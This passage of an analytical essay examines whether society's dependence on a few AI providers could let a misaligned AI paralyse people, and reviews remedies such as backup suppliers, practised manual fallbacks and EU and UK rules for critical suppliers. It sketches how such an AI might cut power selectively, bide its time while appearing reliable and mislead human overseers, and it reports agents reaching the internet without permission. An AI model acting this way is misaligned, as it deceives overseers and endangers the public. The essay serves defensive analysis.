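Work in network science seems to prove in general that systems with hubs are fragile. The best-known result is in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, which Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási published in *Nature* in 2000. They simulated networks losing some of their points. In one kind of network, links join the points at random, so most points have a similar number of links. In a scale-free network, most points have few links and a few hubs have very many. The share of points with *k* links is proportional to *k*^−γ, so if γ is 3, points with 20 links are an eighth as common as points with 10.

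Scale-free networks are very robust against accidents. Removing 5 percent of the points at random hardly changed the length of the average route between the remaining ones, because most of the points removed had few links. Removing the 5 percent with the most links doubled that length. A map of the internet broke into fragments after losing about 3 percent of its points, starting with the best connected.

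If a few AI providers became hubs, humanity could have a long record of harmless failures and still be very vulnerable to an attack on those hubs.

Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues studied two networks that need each other in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010). Their example was Italy's blackout of September 2003, in which power stations and the communications network that controlled them brought each other down. The model works as follows:

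1. Each point in network A needs one particular point in network B, and the other way round.
2. Some points in A fail, and so do their partners in B.
3. The losses cut other points off from the main part of their own network, and those points stop working too.
4. Their partners fail, which cuts off more points, and so on until nothing changes or both networks have collapsed.

If points have *k* randomly placed links on average, a single network keeps a large connected part as long as more than 1/*k* of its points survive the first failure. Two interdependent networks need about 2.46/*k* to survive. With an average of four links per point, a single network falls apart after losing 75 percent of its points, and the interdependent pair after losing about 39 percent. The pair also collapses suddenly, because a large connected part still works just above the threshold and nothing works just below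 it.

These results support premise 5 less than they seem to, partly because of the maps used. Albert, Jeong and Barabási used a map of the internet whose points were whole networks of routers, not individual routers. John Doyle and colleagues argued in 2005 that the most connected routers are mostly at the internet's edges, where they serve many customers, and that its core has many alternative routes. If so, removing the most connected routers would do far less damage than the scale-free model predicts.

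The rule that every point needs its partner is also extreme. In a later 2010 paper, Roni Parshani, Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin let some points work without partners, as a hospital with a generator can, and found that the collapse became gradual once enough points could do so. In this model, fallbacks would also reduce the damage.

Neither of the original models allows for repair or rerouting, but real operators send traffic around broken links and bring damaged stations back. Rerouting usually helps communications networks, but it can hurt a power grid, because electricity that loses one path moves at once to the others and may overload them. The Italian blackout began this way, when a line from Switzerland failed and its load shifted to a second line, which failed too. Italy lost its connections to its neighbors within minutes, and nearly the whole country went dark. Most Italians had power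 again within a day because engineers knew how to restart the system in stages.

The models therefore help with condition 3, since they show how, for a few hours, damage could happen faster than people can repair it. Whether people remain disabled after that depends on who is left to restart the systems, and network models don't include staff.

### The AI has a center of gravity too

An AI runs on chips in data centers, which need electricity, cooling, spare parts and people to install them. Karnofsky recognized that the AIs' servers would be exposed early on, so he gave them a secret headquarters in his scenario. But the AIs would also depend on supplies from outside their buildings, and an AI that shut down the world's power grids and freight would cut off its own electricity and parts.

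How soon this would hurt the AI differs a great deal from one need to the next. The times below are rough judgments:

| What the AI needs | How long it could go without | What robots would have to do to replace people |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | A few days on stored diesel; longer with its own gas supply or power station | Run power stations and maintain lines and pipelines |
| Cooling and repairs | Days to months, as pumps and cables fail | Find and fix faults in buildings designed for people |
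| New chips | Years | Run chip factories and everything that supplies them |

Cutting off an AI's supply of new chips would be too slow to save anybody. If 5 percent of its chips failed each year without replacement, it would still have about 60 percent of them after ten years. Cutting off its electricity or repairs would work better.

An AI that relied on these systems itself would not have to stop all of them. The attackers who cut power in Ukraine chose which breakers to open. An AI that ran a grid could black out the cities and keep the lines to its own data centers live. It could also keep paying the people who run the gas pipelines, possibly without telling them whom they were working for.

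This would be a difficult balance to keep. The workers who supplied the AI would need food, pay, transport and telephones, so part of the economy would have to keep working, and the people in it would not be paralyzed. They would also have physical access to the equipment. Technicians can open a breaker by hand as well as close it, so the manual control that helped restore power in Ukraine in 2015 would also let one person in the right substation cut off a data center. That person would need to know which building mattered, and the AI might have copies elsewhere, but they would not need a working government or phone network.

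People can survive a long shutdown, though with hardship, and then rebuild. An AI in 2026 that lost power everywhere could not come back unless somebody turned it on. Critical dependence weakens this human advantage, because people who could not run the grid without the AI would in effect be negotiating with it while they ran out of food, and might turn it back on.

Robots would reduce the AI's dependence on people in stages. Robots that could maintain data centers and power stations would let the AI do without most of its human workers, so it could paralyze everybody else for months or years. If robots could also make chips and more robots, the AI's own center of gravity would largely disappear. Robots that guarded the sites would take away a lone technician's chance to stop the AI. Warehouse robots are common, but in 2026 no robot workforce can do any of these jobs from start to finish.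 The mines, factories and repair shops needed to support one would take years to build. People could watch this happen, but they would probably welcome it for the same commercial reasons that lead them to delegate office work.

Until then, paralysis would tend to hurt both sides, and an AI that understood this would have a strong reason to wait. The objection is therefore very good evidence against a successful attack soon, but much weaker evidence about later decades.

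### Slow adoption and institutional control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will reach such a position suddenly or without people having a say. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but stayed tools under human control. They argue that a new ability changes little until companies build products around it and organizations then rearrange their work, and that these stages are slow. Safety requirements slow them further in fields where mistakes can kill.

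Narayanan repeated the claim to the political scientist Yascha Mounk in a 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. He thinks AI's effects, good or bad, will arrive over decades because there are so many bottlenecks between what AI can do and those effects. He also thinks people can collectively do a lot to shape how AI changes professions, the economy and democracy. The pair's list of essays, *at a glance*, summarizes a May 2025 essay as claiming that no capability threshold "will lead to sudden impacts." In a May 2026 essay, they ask whether AI's risks require extraordinary government intervention and urge people not to skip the hard work of ordinary governance.

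*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a study of 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces, which found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after people began using them. If that is typical, few employers have yet dismissed the staff who could do the work by hand.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view counts against premise 5 in two ways. First, if adoption is slow, people may depend on AI too little in 2030 for an attack to paralyze anybody. Second, if institutions keep control, an AI will have to perform reliably in less critical settings long before they give it power over critical ones, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the 2025 essay. The swarm of July 2026 partly supports this, because those agents misbehaved in a test, before anyone had put them in charge of a grid.

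The weak point is an AI that performs reliably only because it is waiting for a chance to act against people, since its record would look as good as an aligned AI's. Human supervisors might not notice the difference either. Ben Green reviewed 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people are largely unable to provide the required oversight. In a 2023 mammography experiment, radiologists' accuracy fell from around 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent when they saw false suggestions that they believed came from an AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports both findings.

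Slow adoption counts more against a predicted date than against the center-of-gravity argument itself. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that predictions of superintelligence combine a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about how fast and how far. The center-of-gravity argument depends on the direction but not the speed. Electricity, which Narayanan and Kapoor compare to AI, took decades to spread through factories and homes under considerable regulation, but hospitals, water systems and telephones now fail without it.

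A slow transition could even make the fallbacks worse. If a bank replaced its loan officers with AI in two years, thousands of people would remember the old work, and the bank could hire some of them back. If it took forty years, nearly all of them would have retired. A slow transition does leave time to notice the loss and pay to prevent it, but Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident that institutions would use that time than the record of old air traffic control systems justifies.

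## What would keep such a dependence from forming, and at what cost?

The center-of-gravity argument depends on all five premises, so a remedy that reliably defeated any one of them would be enough. No known remedy is that reliable. Most make one premise less likely, and they cost money every year, even when nothing goes wrong.

### More than one supplier

Buying AI from several suppliers is meant to prevent what premise 2 describes, delegation converging on a few systems. It works best against outages and withdrawals. If one company's data center loses power, or a government orders the company to turn off its model, a customer with a second supplier can move the work. The Pentagon adopted this approach after its dispute with Anthropic.

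Keeping a second AI model as a backup takes more work than signing another contract. The customer has to connect the model to its software, test it on its own tasks and get it through any security review, then repeat much of this whenever either model changes. Some companies put a program in front of their models that sends each request to whichever one is working. If that program fails, staff lose access to all the models unless they can bypass it.

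Computing capacity is a less obvious problem. If a supplier that does a share *s* of all the work fails and its customers move to the others, the others' workload grows by a fraction *s*/(1 − *s*). That is about 22 percent if the failed supplier did 18 percent of the work, and 67 percent if it did 40 percent. A supplier that can sell every hour of its computing has little reason to keep a fifth of its chips idle. A bank might therefore switch suppliers easily in a test but be unable to during a real failure, when the supplier's other customers are all trying to switch too.

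Using several suppliers protects much less against errors, because capable models from different companies often make the same ones. Comparing two models' answers still helps when they disagree, because someone then knows to check them. Nobody knows whether a second supplier would protect against a misaligned AI, since that depends on whether models from rival developers would share aims or cooperate.

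### Fallbacks that people practice

Premise 3 fails if people can restore the essential work before its loss does serious harm, even if they can't match the AI. A port that could move a fifth of its containers by hand, starting with food and medicine, would have much longer to restore the rest of its operations.

Some industries already require this kind of practice. Under mandatory standards, large operators of North America's power grids must show once a year that they can run from backup facilities for at least two hours. The standards also require tests, at least every three years, of the generators that can start without outside power. Because satellite navigation might fail or come under attack, the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, years after dropping it. None of these measures was a response to AI, and a backup control room could easily run the same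 AI as the main one.

British financial rules come closest to a test for critical dependence. Since March 2025, banks and insurers have had to stay within an "impact tolerance" for each important service in severe but plausible scenarios. The tolerance is the longest disruption the firm considers acceptable, so it is an estimate of *H*, the time until losing a function does serious harm. To stay within it, a firm must keep *R*, the time needed to restore the function, shorter than *H*. If regulators required every firm to include losing its main AI model among the scenarios, they would learn a great deal about premise 3. Parliament's Treasury Committee has called for stress tests specific to AI.

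The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires them to test their continuity plans at least once a year and to have exit plans for suppliers that support critical functions. Neither Britain nor the EU seems to require firms to work for a day with their AI turned off. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to stop high-risk systems, including some that help run electricity and water networks, but not that anyone be able to do the work afterward.

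The evidence that practice works is mostly indirect. Crews in Ukraine restored power within hours because they could operate the breakers by hand. Research on skill loss suggests that experienced people lose fairly little skill after months of using AI, so occasional drills may be enough for them. Training new staff would cost more, because they would have to learn work they hardly ever do.

Suppose AI lets ten people do freight booking that used to take a hundred. To handle the most urgent fifth by hand if the AI failed, the company would have to employ twenty people, twice as many as it needs on an ordinary day. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a further obstacle, "anticipatory disinvestment". Once people expect AI to take over a task, firms stop training workers for it and workers stop learning it, even if the AI cannot do it yet. A rule that protected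 manual skills only from the day the AI arrived would be too late for some of them.

Keeping offline records costs less than keeping staff. American banks that belong to Sheltered Harbor, an industry body, copy their customers' account records every night into a vault cut off from their networks. The vault would help a great deal if an AI stopped or wiped a bank's systems, but less if the AI had been falsifying accounts for months, because the vault would then contain the false entries too.

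People can detect falsified records by checking them against the physical world. Suppose an AI has falsified the records of 5 percent of an army's many fuel depots, and soldiers measure the fuel at 60 depots chosen by drawing lots. Their chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. Such checks take little work, but they work only if the AI cannot predict which depots the soldiers will visit and does not handle their reports.

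### Rules for critical suppliers

Regulators can also leave a common point of failure in place and make it harder to break. On 10 July 2026, the British Treasury designated cloud companies belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as the first Critical Third Parties, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) began overseeing them three days later.

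According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), the four companies must manage risks to the critical services they provide to finance and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. The regulators can demand information, assess the companies' resilience, and make and enforce rules. Banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans. The oversight covers only services to finance, so any benefit to a hospital or port that uses the same cloud is incidental.

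DORA has a similar scheme. Each financial firm keeps a register of its contracts for digital services. Three EU authorities use the registers to work out how many firms rely on a supplier, how important those firms are, what the supplier does for them, and how hard it would be to replace, as Libnanews' *Banks* explains. For each supplier they judge critical, a lead authority reviews how it manages risk and makes recommendations. The registers may be the most valuable part of the law, because premise 2 is very hard to test without a map of who depends on whom.

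The first list of critical providers under DORA, from November 2025, has 19 companies, according to HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA*. It includes large cloud companies, data center operators, telecoms companies and financial technology firms (TLT, *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*). Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) notes that some companies that arguably qualify are missing, and that a global outage happened on the day the list came out. The outage was at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites and is not on the list.

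#### Do the rules cover AI developers?

Both regimes could cover AI developers, but their first lists include no company whose main business is developing models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. According to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*, DORA applies to any outside company that supplies software, cloud computing or data analytics, which presumably includes companies that sell access to a language model. The authorities update the DORA list every year, and the British Treasury can designate as many companies as it likes. The Treasury's July announcement describes its four designated companies as cloud and technology providers and does not mention AI, although Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026) links the designations to the Treasury Committee's report on AI in finance.

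Regulators have some indirect coverage of AI models. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell access to these models through their clouds, so regulators could examine that service if they consider it systemic. But if a bank uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon, the regulators oversee Amazon, not Anthropic.

The AI Act does regulate model developers, but it selects them mostly by how capable their models are, whereas DORA's test is how many firms depend on a supplier. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Hacker and colleagues object that this threshold may miss a small model deeply built into critical infrastructure, while catching a huge model that few institutions rely on. A developer could therefore satisfy the AI Act even if half the banks in Europe had no way to replace its model.

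#### How far the rules reach

Most of the important suppliers are American. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that control over cloud providers could remain limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. Britain has the same difficulty, since the Amazon company it designated is a subsidiary in Luxembourg, while the fault that disrupted Lloyds Bank in October 2025 was in Virginia. A European regulator also could not have overruled the American order that led Anthropic to turn off Fable 5.

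DORA's strongest penalty is also awkward to use. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to stop using a supplier. ECB Banking Supervision (2025) warned that banks had outsourced some critical functions to cloud companies that are "difficult or impossible to replace". As such a supplier knows, cutting it off would cause the kind of outage that DORA exists to prevent.

It is too early to tell whether the oversight works. DORA has at least produced a baseline. Solutions Magazine's *Of the 3,383 incidents recorded in 2025, cybersecurity accounted for only 10%* reports that nearly a third of the major incidents began with a failure at a third party. A more direct test may come between 2027 and 2029, when the ECB plans to examine banks' dependence on cloud companies. Libnanews reports that the ECB will look at whether banks can maintain or restore critical functions when a supplier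 can no longer provide them.

The British regime's slowness may be a bigger weakness than its scope. Parliament created it in 2023, its rules came into force in January 2025, and the first designations took another 18 months. In the same three years, generative AI went from a novelty to something most large British financial firms used.

### The case for large suppliers

Spreading work over many small suppliers could make each bank easier to attack, because large suppliers often have better AI for defense. The ECB makes this argument in Wendelborn's *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026), a chapter of its *Financial Stability Review*.

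The advantage grows as attackers get faster. In *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's whole financial system, says it expects the newest models to cut the time banks have to fix a flaw. The models may also find more serious flaws than banks can keep up with. Banks that ran their own systems would each have to install every fix, and the slowest would stay exposed the longest.

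Many banks are probably not ready to defend themselves alone. In May 2026, Luis de Guindos, then the ECB's vice-president, judged euro area banks broadly unprepared for models like Mythos, according to CPO Magazine's *ECB Warning to Euro Banks*.

This is a good argument against every bank running its own computers, but a much weaker one against fallbacks, since a bank can use Amazon's cloud every day and still keep offline records and a few loan officers who can judge an application unaided. The argument also assumes that the defending AI would act in the bank's interest. A supplier that protects its customers with a frontier model may have to give that model wide access to their systems, and if the model were misaligned, that access would satisfy much of premise 4. *When machines attack*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, lists better defense among the benefits of frontier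 AI and greater dependence on third parties among its risks.

### Would national AI systems help?

In its review, the ECB also objects that most large providers are based outside the EU, according to CNA. The ESRB wants the EU to build its own capacity, expertise and "strategic autonomy" in this area. A European model of comparable ability would have helped in June 2026, when an American order cut off European users.

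How much diversity a national model adds depends on how a country builds it. In 2025, AI Singapore, a government-backed program, based a version of its Southeast Asian language model, SEA-LION, on Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. Nobody can withdraw weights already on Singapore's computers, so the model protects well against a supplier cutting off access. But it probably inherits many of Qwen's blind spots, and it could inherit misaligned aims if Qwen had any. Swiss universities trained their model, Apertus, from scratch, though they used Nvidia's chips, as nearly everybody does.

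A national system can also become the one hub its country depends on. Suppose ten countries each run their key functions on their own AI, and each AI has a 5 percent chance of being misaligned and attacking. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one country is attacked is 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰), but the chance that all ten are is only about one in 10 trillion. If all ten shared one AI, both chances would be 5 percent.

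National systems would make an attack in at least one country eight times as likely and an attack in all of them far less likely. That is probably a good exchange for humanity as a whole, because unaffected countries could help the affected one or attack the AI's servers from outside. The one-in-10-trillion figure assumes that the systems fail independently, but developers who use similar data and training methods may well produce similar faults.

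Each country has to pay the high costs of training and computing, and most would still get a weaker model than they could rent, which brings back the problem of defending against cyberattacks. Kulveit and colleagues raise a political objection to such remedies. When the state steps in to correct the economy, people depend more on the state, which has its own reasons to stop listening to them once AI does the state's work.

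### Keeping some decisions with people

The most direct remedy is not to delegate, which targets premise 1. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries give up little by accepting this limit, because the decision is rare and automating it would gain them little, although neither can verify that the other complies. Limits require greater sacrifices where speed matters. Missile defense already has to be automatic, and a bank whose staff checked every card payment would soon lose its customers.

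Requiring a person to sign off on a decision also protects less than it seems to, because an AI can mislead that person, and Green's review of oversight policies gives little reason to expect them to notice. Limits on an AI's permissions may be more useful, and they target premise 4. An AI that can read a power grid's data but cannot send it commands could not open a breaker. Such limits need testing too, since OpenAI's agents in July 2026 had no permission to use the internet but reached it through a software store.

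Kulveit and colleagues propose wider limits. Regulators would require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict how autonomous AI may be in certain fields, and limit AI ownership of assets. Progressive taxes on revenue from AI would pay for human participation in key sectors. The taxes are probably the most relevant to paralysis, because they could pay for the people who would serve as a fallback.

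They also want statistics on human influence, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes and how much AI systems spend without supervision. These figures would track premise 1 fairly well, but they would miss a bank whose loan officers could no longer work without AI, even though the AI made no decisions.

They concede that all these limits sacrifice some of the value AI could produce, and that the more value a limit sacrifices, the harder companies will try to get around it. A country that adopted such limits alone might also fall behind, so that the strongest economies would be the ones whose people had the least influence. They therefore expect the limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

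Preventing paralysis should be somewhat easier than preventing gradual disempowerment. People would only have to remain able to run a limited number of essential functions for a few weeks or months, rather than remain competitive with AI across the whole economy.

### Who pays for spare capacity?

Even a modest fallback can be a bad investment for the company that has to buy it, although it would save money overall. Suppose a backup costs a payments company £2 million a year, and the company expects a disastrous AI failure once in 50 years. If the failure would cost the company £50 million, the backup saves it £1 million a year on average, so the company will not buy it. If the failure would also cost shops and their customers £200 million, the backup saves all of them combined £5 million a year. A company that does buy the backup also risks being undercut by rivals that don't, at least until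 a failure happens.

A rule that applies to every firm removes the rival's advantage, at least within one country, and customers pay through higher prices. Governments can also pay for readiness directly or make consumers pay for it. Britain's capacity market, funded through electricity bills, pays power stations to be available when electricity is scarce.

Oil reserves are the best precedent for maintaining a fallback. Countries in the International Energy Agency have to hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, which no oil company would hold for its own benefit. According to the ECB, withdrawals from petroleum reserves helped the euro area economy withstand the energy disruptions of 2026. Governments had paid for those reserves through many years when they did not need them.

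Unlike oil in a tank, a skill has to be used to last. A reserve of people who can run a port by hand would need wages and regular practice, which would slow the port down. Under the American dockworkers' ban on fully automated terminals, ports already pay for something like this. The union won the ban by threatening to strike, which works only while the ports still need dockworkers.
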